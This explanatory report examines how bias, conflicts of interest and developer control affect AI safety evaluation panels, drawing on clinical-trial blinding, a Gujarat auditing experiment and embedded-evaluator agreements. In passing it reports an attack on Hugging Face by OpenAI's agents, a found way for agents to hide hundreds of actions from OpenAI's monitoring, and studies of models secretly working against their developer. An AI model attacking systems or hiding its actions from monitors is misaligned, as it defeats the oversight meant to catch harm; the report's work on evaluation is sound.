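Rules based on shares and contracts don't work well for prejudice. Kalkar and colleagues write that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. They accept that evaluators may have views about AI, as long as those views don't decide the findings in advance. The EU's form partly covers opinions, since candidates must list positions in which they represented interests or "defended an opinion" in the field during the past five years. The chair of a heart panel can also ask anyone who seems to be biasing a discussion to leave, whether or not that person has a tie.

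Excluding everyone with strong public views is an easy rule to apply, but it favours people who have never written about the subject over people who have studied it. Someone who has kept quiet may be just as prejudiced. A developer could also easily use the rule to remove its critics, since their articles are simple to find.

An organiser can also balance opposed views. Suppose three open-minded members score a model's danger at 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, a committed alarmist gives it 10, and a committed sceptic gives it 2. The mean is 6.0, the same as for the three open-minded members alone, but only because the organiser happened to choose two equally extreme people. If the sceptic gives 0, the mean falls to 5.6. A balanced pair is more useful before scoring, because the alarmist will keep attacking the model after the sceptic would have stopped, and the sceptic will look hard for errors in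 whatever the alarmist finds.

Balance also requires someone to decide what the two sides are and how many seats each deserves. If nine in ten qualified chemists agree that a synthesis route works, a panel with one chemist from each side makes the question look much more open than it is.

Choosing members for open-mindedness avoids this problem but requires more judgement. Forum AI, a company that recruits experts to evaluate AI answers on politics and news, describes this approach in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*. It looks for people who can state opposing arguments fairly, and warns that a "perfectly balanced nose count" can undermine independent thinking. It also argues that well-known experts will stay independent to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation may keep experts from being influenced by money, but someone famous for an opinion can lose face by changing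 it. Forum AI sells access to its experts, so it has an interest in presenting them as trustworthy.

An organiser can set up the test for prejudice described earlier by asking each candidate in advance to write down how dangerous they expect the model to be and what result would change their mind. Nobody appears to have compared recusal, exclusion and balanced membership on AI safety panels. It is probably most sensible to combine them by excluding people who can't name such a result, then seeking a mix of views among the rest.

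### Google's AI ethics council

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on ethical questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council just over a week after announcing it, saying it could not work as intended.

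James's critics argued that her views were directly relevant to the council's work, since facial recognition and automated decisions can harm the groups she had spoken about. James wrote in the Washington Post that they had met her with hostility instead of discussion. Her defenders could argue that a council without conservatives would have had little credibility with half the country. Both arguments have some merit because the council was meant to advise on values, and a member's moral views are part of what they contribute to that advice. The same views would be a poor reason to remove a chemist who only checks whether a synthesis route works.

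Google also had no agreed way to deal with an objection to a member. If the organiser publishes the grounds for exclusion before naming anyone, and someone other than the developer rules on objections, the panel can lose one member and continue.

### The dispute over effective altruism

A similar dispute arose over AI evaluators in 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would police. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and some of its members regard AI as a threat to human survival. One of the lead outside investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic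 employee had recently moved to METR.

These criticisms combine a suspected prejudice with possible conflicts of interest, which would usually bias an assessment in opposite directions. Someone convinced that AI may kill everyone would tend to exaggerate a model's dangers, while someone with a spouse or former colleagues at a developer might play them down. An evaluator could have both biases, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

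METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to evaluating models. The timing is important, but METR's reply doesn't show when talks about the board seat began. Under the heart bodies' rules, a spouse's seat on a company's board would disqualify a member.

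The charge of prejudice is harder to assess. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff share friends and ideas about risk, which could produce an intellectual "monoculture". This is a reasonable concern about the field, because members who all worry about the same dangers may overlook others, but it has little bearing on any particular finding. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR agreed that the risk was very low, which would be surprising if its evaluators were determined to find a catastrophe.

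The alternative evaluators have ties of their own. Curi mentions the contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Those companies would be reviewing direct competitors. Excluding everyone with links to effective altruism would therefore replace one set of possible biases with another, and would remove many of the few people with experience of the work. Adding members who worry more about everyday harms, or who doubt the catastrophic ones, would make panels less uniform in outlook without losing that experience.

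### When a member declares a tie midway

Ties can also arise after an assessment has begun. Members of the heart panels must announce any change in their ties at the start of every meeting, and members of the EU panel must update their declarations when their circumstances change. If the FDA learns of an interest less than 30 days before a meeting, the 2010 text of the law, published by the US government's publishing office (GPO), requires any waiver to be disclosed by the day of the meeting.

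These rules leave open what to do with work the member has already done. An AI panel could use the following procedure:

1. The member stops work, and the organiser saves their scores, notes, transcripts and drafts. The member says when the tie began, counting a first conversation about a job as the beginning.
2. Someone outside both the panel and the developer decides whether the tie matters, using thresholds that the panel published before it started. This person shouldn't know whether the member's findings favour the developer.
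3. If the tie is minor, the member returns to work and the panel discloses it. Otherwise the member leaves, though the panel can still call them as a witness.
4. The organiser lists everything the member has done since the tie began and repairs each part separately. The panel drops their scores, and another member rewrites their text from the evidence. If colleagues heard their arguments, the panel goes back to the scores it recorded before the discussion or brings in new members. Another specialist looks for tests that the member should have run. Findings that someone else can reproduce stay in.
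5. The organiser appoints a replacement if nobody else on the panel has the same expertise, or if too few members without ties remain.
6. The panel publishes the tie, its starting date, the decision and the reasons, along with the result before and after the repairs. If the organiser can't find a replacement for a sole specialist, the panel reports that question as unanswered.

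## Blind scoring and re-scoring

Recusal protects a panel only from ties the organiser knows about. Blind scoring can also protect against undeclared ties and some prejudices, because a member who can't tell which company's model wrote an answer can't favour that company. An organiser can hide several things, and hiding each one removes a different cue.

| What the organiser hides | Bias that loses its cue | Bias that can remain |
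|---|---|---|
| The developer's name | Favouring or punishing a company | Severity towards every model |
| The model version | Assuming a newer model is more dangerous, or defending an earlier verdict | Wrong beliefs about what is dangerous |
| The test condition, such as whether a team had AI help | Assuming that AI help must, or can't, make a difference | Severity towards every plan |
| Other members' scores | Copying colleagues or deferring to them | Errors that members share from their training |

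Blinding works best when a panel makes a comparison. Suppose the biologist who thinks AI-assisted weapons are a fantasy grades 20 plans, ten from teams with a model and ten from teams with only the internet. If she doesn't know which are which, she can't mark down only the plans that had AI help, so the gap between the two groups' scores stays about right. But if all 20 plans come from teams with a model and she has to rate how dangerous they are, she can call every one harmless, even if the developer's name is hidden.

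### What blinding changed in clinical trials

The best measurements of the effect of blinding come from medicine. In some randomised trials, two assessors judge the same patients, but only one of them knows who received which treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled trials of this kind with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) did the same for scores on a scale, such as the severity of wrinkles. Most of the outcomes in both reviews required a lot of personal judgement.

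| | 2012 review | 2013 review |
|---|---|---|
| Trials pooled | 21 | 16 |
| Patients | 4,391 | 2,854 |
| Average exaggeration by unblinded assessors | 36% (odds ratio) | 68% (effect size) |
| 95% confidence interval | 4% to 57% | 14% to 230% |

The odds ratio is for bad outcomes, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. If blind assessors count 25 failures among 100 treated patients and 40 among 100 others, the odds ratio is 0.5. A 36% exaggeration would lower it to 0.32. An unblinded assessor could cause that by recording successes for only about seven treated patients whom the blind assessors counted as failures.

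The real trials were similar. In the median trial, changing the verdict on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Blind and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, slightly higher than the rate of agreement among the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI. A result can therefore be badly biased even when assessors agree that often.

The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blind assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. They made the treatment look better by being more lenient with treated patients, not by marking down the untreated ones. A member of an AI panel who favours one developer might likewise look like a generally lenient grader who is somewhat more lenient with one company.

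The effect of unblinding varied widely between trials, and in some the unblinded assessors were less optimistic than the blinded ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that conscientious assessors may overcompensate for a bias they expect in themselves. The team therefore warns against using the average exaggeration to correct the result of any particular trial.

Knowledge of the treatment may not explain the whole gap either. The largest exaggeration in the 2013 review came from a trial of a wrinkle filler. The doctors who had treated the patients examined them in person, and found an effect more than three times as large as the one found by investigators who saw only photographs. Photographs may show wrinkles less well. In the six trials where both assessors used the same procedure, the average exaggeration was not statistically significant, at 0.09 standard deviations, compared with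 0.30 in the other ten.

Most other research compares trials that used blind assessors with separate trials that didn't, and some of it found no effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020) found no average difference. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found none for side effects across 858 trials, even where identifying a side effect required judgement (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.11). This is relevant because AI safety panels also judge harm.

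These comparisons have their own weaknesses, because trials with blind assessors may differ from the rest in many other ways, and an average of zero can result from large biases in opposite directions. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies and rated the evidence from comparisons within trials as more certain. For yes-or-no outcomes, those comparisons gave an average exaggeration of 14% (8% to 19%), well below the 36% in the 2012 review.

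An organiser of an AI panel can't tell in advance whether blinding would affect its members. The case for blinding them anyway is that it costs little compared with running the tests.

### A laboratory trial with blind scoring

At least one large AI safety experiment has used blind scoring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half the participants could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and the rest had only the internet.

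An independent statistician randomly assigned people to the groups and entered the assignments into a database that hid them from the staff. The only exceptions were two couriers, who collected the samples but had no part in scoring or analysis. Each participant labeled samples with a secret code. The team mixed samples from both groups before testing them, so that no one could infer a sample's group from when it arrived. The team also wrote its analysis code before learning the assignments.

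In the main result, 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the internet group completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Developers have also released much more capable models since then.

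Blinding was particularly useful when the team changed a scoring threshold after the experiment ended. The team cut the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little material to reach the old one. It did this before it knew the assignments, which researchers could have used to choose whichever threshold gave the result they wanted.

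Most of the scoring left little room for bias even without blinding, because the readings came from instruments such as an automated cell counter. Blinding should matter more when a panel rates uplift. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried. Blind scoring also can't correct a bias in the choice of tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the trial. According to Hong and colleagues, funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

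### Why AI panels are harder to blind

A model's answer may reveal which model wrote it, whereas a cell sample doesn't show whether a chatbot helped to grow it. Models have characteristic phrases, layouts and ways of refusing. Some AI graders can recognise their own writing, and an expert who uses several chatbots every day may also be able to tell them apart. An organiser can remove names and formatting, or have every answer rewritten in one style. But even a small change of wording can correct a technical error or introduce one, so a specialist would have to compare the two versions.

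The organiser can check whether the blinding worked by asking members to guess each transcript's developer after they have scored. If 40 transcripts come equally from four developers, a member who is only guessing will get about ten right, and will get 16 or more right only about 3% of the time. But a member who thinks one company's models are reckless may name that company whenever an answer looks dangerous. If the company's answers really are more dangerous, the member will guess better than chance without having recognised anyone's style.

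Hiding the model's name is pointless if everyone on the panel knows that the developer has hired them to assess its new model. The organiser would have to mix in transcripts from other models, which would add work for panel members, who are already scarce.

Red-teamers are even harder to blind. They talk to the model for hours, its answers may reveal who made it, and they often choose attacks that exploit a particular model's known weaknesses. An organiser may still be able to hide from them whether they are attacking the new version or the previous one. A more reliable approach is to have one expert attack the model and another score the transcripts blind. Each of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 did both jobs.

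Blind scorers also need enough context to recognise harm. A question about a lethal dose may be routine from a nurse but alarming from someone who has just described a grudge, so the scorer should see the whole conversation. If some of the context would identify the developer, members can first score without it, then score again with it and give a reason for any change. A review team can't do most of its work this way, because a safety case depends on the developer's own security, staff and record.

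Some of the context scorers use comes from their own lives. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming method that a Google team tried on one of the company's models. When an attacker had tried to elicit hate speech about a demographic group, annotators from that group judged in 50% of cases that the model had broken the rule, compared with 41% for other annotators. Annotators from the group objected more often to indirect references. Removing such references to disguise the model would hide some harm from the people best able to spot it.

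### Arbitration between members who disagree

STAR also had a procedure for large disagreements. Two annotators independently rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two steps apart, a third annotator read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave their own rating and reasons. The team kept all three ratings instead of letting the third replace the others.

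In the examples Weidinger and colleagues examined, the arbitrators usually weighed both arguments. They also identified what the dispute was about, such as whether a story containing a stereotype promotes it. An organiser could use that information to find and fix an unclear rule, which they couldn't do from an average of the two ratings. But the team judged the benefit by reading examples and did not test whether arbitrated ratings were more accurate than a third independent rating would have been.

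Arbitration would catch a wildly biased member more easily than a subtly biased one. On STAR's scale, "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one step apart, so a disagreement between them doesn't trigger arbitration even though it decides whether the model passed. A panel that uses a threshold should send every disagreement that crosses it to an arbitrator, however small.

The arbitrator also reads the biased member's arguments and may find them persuasive. As with a panel discussion, recording a private score beforehand would show how much the arguments changed the arbitrator's judgment.

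### Repairing an assessment after scoring

Sometimes an organiser discovers a bias only after the panel has finished. It is tempting to estimate the bias and subtract it from the member's scores, but one assessment rarely contains enough cases for a good estimate. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* argues that no analysis can reliably correct for bias from a lack of blinding once it has entered the results. Judging the same evidence again is safer. The following procedure is a proposal, and it has no track record on AI panels:

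1. The organiser saves an unalterable copy of the original record, including private and final scores, notes, complete transcripts, failed attacks, and the exact model version and settings.
2. The organiser recalculates the result without the biased member, using the panel's original rule, whether that was a mean, a median or a trimmed mean. If the members never conferred, the repair to the scores can stop here.
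3. If they did confer, a fresh panel with the same expertise scores the raw transcripts blind. Extracts won't do, because the biased member may have chosen them. The new members shouldn't know which way the suspected bias ran, or they may overcompensate.
4. The organiser mixes in cases that a sound panel has already scored, to measure drift, meaning any difference in severity between the old panel and the new one.
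5. The organiser combines the scores by a rule written down before anyone saw the new ones. Otherwise the organiser could choose whichever rule gives the more convenient verdict.
6. The organiser publishes the original and repaired results together, with the reason for the repair.

Suppose five panel members scored the danger of 30 transcripts from 0 to 10, and the developer treats a transcript as dangerous if its average score is 5.5 or more. A fresh panel of five scores the same transcripts along with 20 older cases, and it gives the older cases 0.4 points more on average than the sound panel did.

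| Calculation | Average danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 4.6 | Not dangerous |
| Original panel without the biased member | 5.2 | Not dangerous |
| Fresh panel | 6.3 | Dangerous |
| Fresh panel, adjusted for drift | 5.9 | Dangerous |

Removing the biased member wasn't enough, because that member had already influenced the others. If each score has a noise standard deviation of 1.5 and members' errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from 5.4 to 6.4, which just includes a passing score. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of older cases. With 80 of them, the interval would narrow to 5.6 to 6.2.

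The older cases must come from a panel that the biased member didn't influence. If that member had also lowered those cases' scores by a point, the fresh panel would appear a point too severe, and adjusting for drift would put the bias back into the result.

Re-scoring only a sample of the transcripts would save time but could easily miss the problem. Suppose bias produced six wrong verdicts out of 200, the 3% that was enough to distort a typical trial in the 2012 review. A random sample of 20 would have a 53% chance of containing none of them. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using blind assessment of a subsample to validate unblinded results for much the same reason. If a panel can't re-score everything, it should start with the transcripts near the threshold, where a small bias can change the verdict.

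### Tests that nobody ran

A fresh panel can score only what the original panel recorded. If a red-teamer stopped after five attempts because she was sure the model was safe, there is no sixth transcript to re-score. Another expert has to run the missing tests on the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and settings.

That version may no longer be available. Developers replace models every few months and can change a model's safeguards without changing its name. Partway through the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, the participants with AI gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Repeating that trial would require the original models, the same release timetable and another 153 novices.

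Testing a successor can partly substitute for testing the older model. If a more capable model with the same safeguards can't help with a dangerous task, the older model probably couldn't either. If the successor can help, that doesn't show whether the older model could, and the organiser should report that question as unanswered.

Even the same version of a model can respond differently each time to the same prompt. An attack that works one time in ten will often fail five times in a row, so failing to reproduce a finding is weak evidence that a biased member invented or exaggerated it, and weaker still if the member saved the transcript.

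The organiser can prevent some of these problems before the assessment starts. A contract can require the developer to keep the tested version and its settings available to the panel for a fixed period after publication. The organiser can also log every attempt automatically, so that if a member's bias is discovered later, the organiser can at least tell which tests are missing.

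## Independent review and who appoints the evaluators

Recusal, blind scoring and re-scoring work only if whoever runs the panel wants an accurate result. A developer that chooses the members can get a biased result even if every member is honest. Suppose ten evaluators differ only in severity, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point on a 0 to 10 scale of danger. If the developer knows their past ratings and invites the three most lenient, the panel's mean will be about 1.1 points too low on average, and its median about 1.0 point too low. The members would have no ties to declare, hiding the developer's name wouldn't make them less lenient, and removing one of them would hardly change the result.

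A developer that can block publication can skew the published results even if every evaluator is honest. If four of ten reviews are unfavourable and the developer blocks two of those, the unfavourable share the public sees falls from 40% to 25% (two of eight). Payment probably biases reviews more slowly, as evaluators learn which kinds of report lead to another contract. An independent review of a finished assessment has the same weaknesses if the developer appoints the reviewers, pays them and can stop them from publishing.

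### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The closest thing to a direct test of these problems is an experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how the auditors were assigned and paid, then checked their readings (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

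Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At the average price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

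1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900 at the time).
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning. These colleges never audited this class of factory, so they weren't competing with the auditors for work.
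4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors of those factories had no warning that this might happen.

| | Old system | New system |
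|---|---|---|
| Excess of passing readings in audits over re-measurements | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, when re-measured | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them, since auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the colleges found.

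Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, on factories slightly over the limit, so those factories had less to fear from an honest report. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

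### Why the parts are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each change separately. The changes probably depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor known to be lenient would keep getting work despite occasional re-measurement. If someone else assigned the auditors but nobody checked their readings, a factory could secretly pay for a good report. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests has a reason to invent the results, whoever assigned the work.

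Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But all these auditors became eligible for it at once, so another change at the same time could explain the jump.

The experiment is good evidence that the whole package worked, but much weaker evidence for any single part. A developer that adopted only a pooled fee, for example, couldn't cite the Gujarat results as proof that its evaluators were unbiased.

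AI assessment also lacks some of the conditions that made the package work. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, but a second expert who reads a safety case can only offer another judgement. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of factories, while AI has a few leading developers and a few dozen evaluators. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory over an unfavourable report, whereas a voluntary evaluator can only publish its report, and sometimes cannot do so.

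Re-measurement can still be adapted by having a second evaluator check a random sample of the claims in each AI assessment. With so few assessments, checking only one in five would leave most of them unchecked. If an evaluator has shaded ten of the 50 claims in a report, a random sample of ten has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The second evaluator would still have to recognise the shading, which is easier for a claim about how many attacks succeeded than for one about whether the remaining risk is low.

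### METR's review in May 2026 and what followed

METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research met one of the Gujarat conditions, because METR takes no payment for risk assessments. But Anthropic decided which internal evidence to share and could veto publication.

Besides the public report, Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the survey questions with details of the follow-ups. METR also used material from an earlier review of a different Anthropic report, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

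That access let METR criticize the survey's wording, which an outsider who read only the public summary could not have done. Employees read in the title and opening that the survey would help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended more neutral questions, more respondents and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

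METR also criticised Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. It said that AI could dramatically accelerate research, for example by doing all the engineering and running all the experiments, while people still set its direction. No survey could resolve this objection. The developer's choice of question can bias an assessment even if every answer is accurate, and a reviewer who only checks the answers would miss that bias.

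METR kept its access after the unfavourable review and went on to review two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It published the first review on 20 October and the second, of the section on automated research, on 5 November. METR had said in May that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control over publication to redactions, and in October Anthropic agreed to this for METR's embedded staff. This is encouraging, but it shows only how Anthropic treated one well-known evaluator, and there is no such record for evaluators that developers never invite.

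### Early trials inside the companies

Developers tried embedded evaluation before announcing general terms for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The evaluator found several new weaknesses. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, but METR could share only a redacted version with some of its own staff (METR, 2026). Most of the evaluator's colleagues therefore couldn't check the work, which removed much of the protection a panel offers against one member's bias.

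METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar test in July and August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received 61 pages, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

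These trials helped the developers learn about real flaws, but they were less useful to outsiders trying to judge how safe the companies were, because the developers controlled most of what outsiders could read.

### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI announced

Anthropic announced broader terms on 15 October 2026. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

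Anthropic is creating three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrowly defined work and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is at the highest level, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. SecureBio is at the lowest level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. The prospect could make SecureBio more cautious, because the company it is reviewing will make that decision.

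OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the evaluators METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI offers access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

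Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

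| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee, but developers have given it model access and tokens | Not stated in the reported terms | Not stated in the reported terms |
| Who may publish | METR, without approval | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | Apollo, subject to OpenAI's conditions |
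| What the developer can remove | Narrowly defined information | Anything, by withholding approval | Confidential information, including supporting evidence |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | It can challenge them publicly without revealing the content | No separate right stated in the reported terms | It can explain their effect on the conclusions |

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing rumors as fact. But if an employee says that a manager ignored a warning, and there is no other record, the reader may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

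### Trade secrets and the limits of publication rights

Developers have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because evaluators inside a company may see how it trains its models and could take that knowledge to a rival. But the same information can matter for safety. For example, a new training method might be one of the company's most valuable secrets and also the reason its model has learned to hide mistakes. Readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph would have helped a competitor or embarrassed the developer.

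METR published its demands the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or access limits. Anthropic's reported terms meet part of the last demand because they let METR publicly question redactions.

Charnock and colleagues go further and want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator stating whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. Serious concerns that the developer hasn't resolved would go to its board or another oversight body. They also suggest protecting secrets without silencing evaluators, through measures such as limiting what evaluators can take out of the building and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. These measures reduce the need for redactions, but someone still has to settle disputes over those that remain.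 An arbitrator who had seen the full text and had no tie to either side would be better placed to do this than the developer.

Publication rights also don't help if evaluators choose to hold back. METR is unusually candid about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where it writes that its need for good relations with companies affected its decisions, including which redactions it disputed, and that it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. It also designed the project so that a company could leave silently. METR may have judged correctly that a less accommodating project would have had no participants, but the companies covered in the report still partly shaped it.

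*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) explains why being allowed to take part isn't the same as being independent. An independent evaluator must be free to choose its methods and publish its findings, have the practical means to run and repeat its tests, and be able to continue over time. The researchers examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests while others controlled the computers, funding or model access had partial independence at most. METR's terms at Anthropic are strong on publication but leave it dependent on Anthropic for access, so it could publish a damning report and still be unable to check a year later whether anything had changed.

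### Shared funders and staff

Bak-Coleman argued in November 2026 that when evaluators refuse developers' money, their funding often still comes indirectly from the AI industry. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, which finance evaluators. He also gives examples of staff movement, including Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, an organisation in his map of the field. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and led the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity in the effective altruism movement.

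Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and charities linked to the oil industry paid the inspectors. He expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold theirs. He replies that individual good conduct doesn't change the structure. He also cites METR's own policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

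His criticism has force by that test, because many reasonable people would want to know about these links. It is weaker as evidence that any particular finding is wrong, because he doesn't compare the findings of evaluators who have these links with those of evaluators who don't. The oil analogy also assumes that the donors want lenient findings, while other critics of effective altruism suspect the movement of exaggerating the danger. Researchers would learn more by giving the same evidence to evaluators with and without these funders than by mapping more of their careers.

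How much control a donor has also matters. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource if the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period, and credits from a technology provider as only partly the evaluator's own. This distinction is sensible for the length of a grant, but it applies less well to renewal, when an evaluator with one main donor has as much reason to be agreeable as a contractor with one main client.

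Shared donors and former colleagues also make it likelier that several evaluators will make the same mistake.

### Other ways to appoint and pay

Several proposals would take some power away from developers. Each removes a source of bias and can introduce another.

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | Bias it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Leniency to keep one developer's business | Loyalty to whoever runs the fund, or to the industry as a whole |
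| Assignment by a public body | The developer's choice of a lenient evaluator | Political preferences in the choice |
| Licensing | Evaluators with obvious conflicts or too little skill | A uniform outlook among those who meet the licensing standard |
| Insurers | Indifference to losses that the insurer would have to cover | Neglect of harm beyond the policy's limit |
| Rotation | Growing loyalty and reluctance to reverse past approvals | Dependence on the developer to explain unfamiliar systems |
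| Second evaluator | Errors particular to the original evaluator | False confidence if the two share a bias |

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that the law would require AI companies to pay into. A separate administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators, and neither the companies nor the evaluators would help run the fund. Part of the money would be reserved for repeating tests, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block a repeat. This would answer much of Bak-Coleman's objection to charitable donors, though it would replace their money with the industry's. The law would have to set the fees, because an administrator that depended on voluntary payments would have to keep the companies happy. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, has a separate trust but still relies on Meta to add money to it.

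Random assignment would help even with very few evaluators. If only three were qualified and their severity differed by a standard deviation of one point, a developer that always picked the most lenient would lower the average rating by about 0.85 points. A random draw would remove that bias. The public body would still decide who was on the list, and a government that wanted its own companies to lead might leave out the harshest evaluators. A government feuding with a company might leave out the most lenient. Random assignment from a published list makes either kind of interference easier to see than choosing an evaluator case by case.

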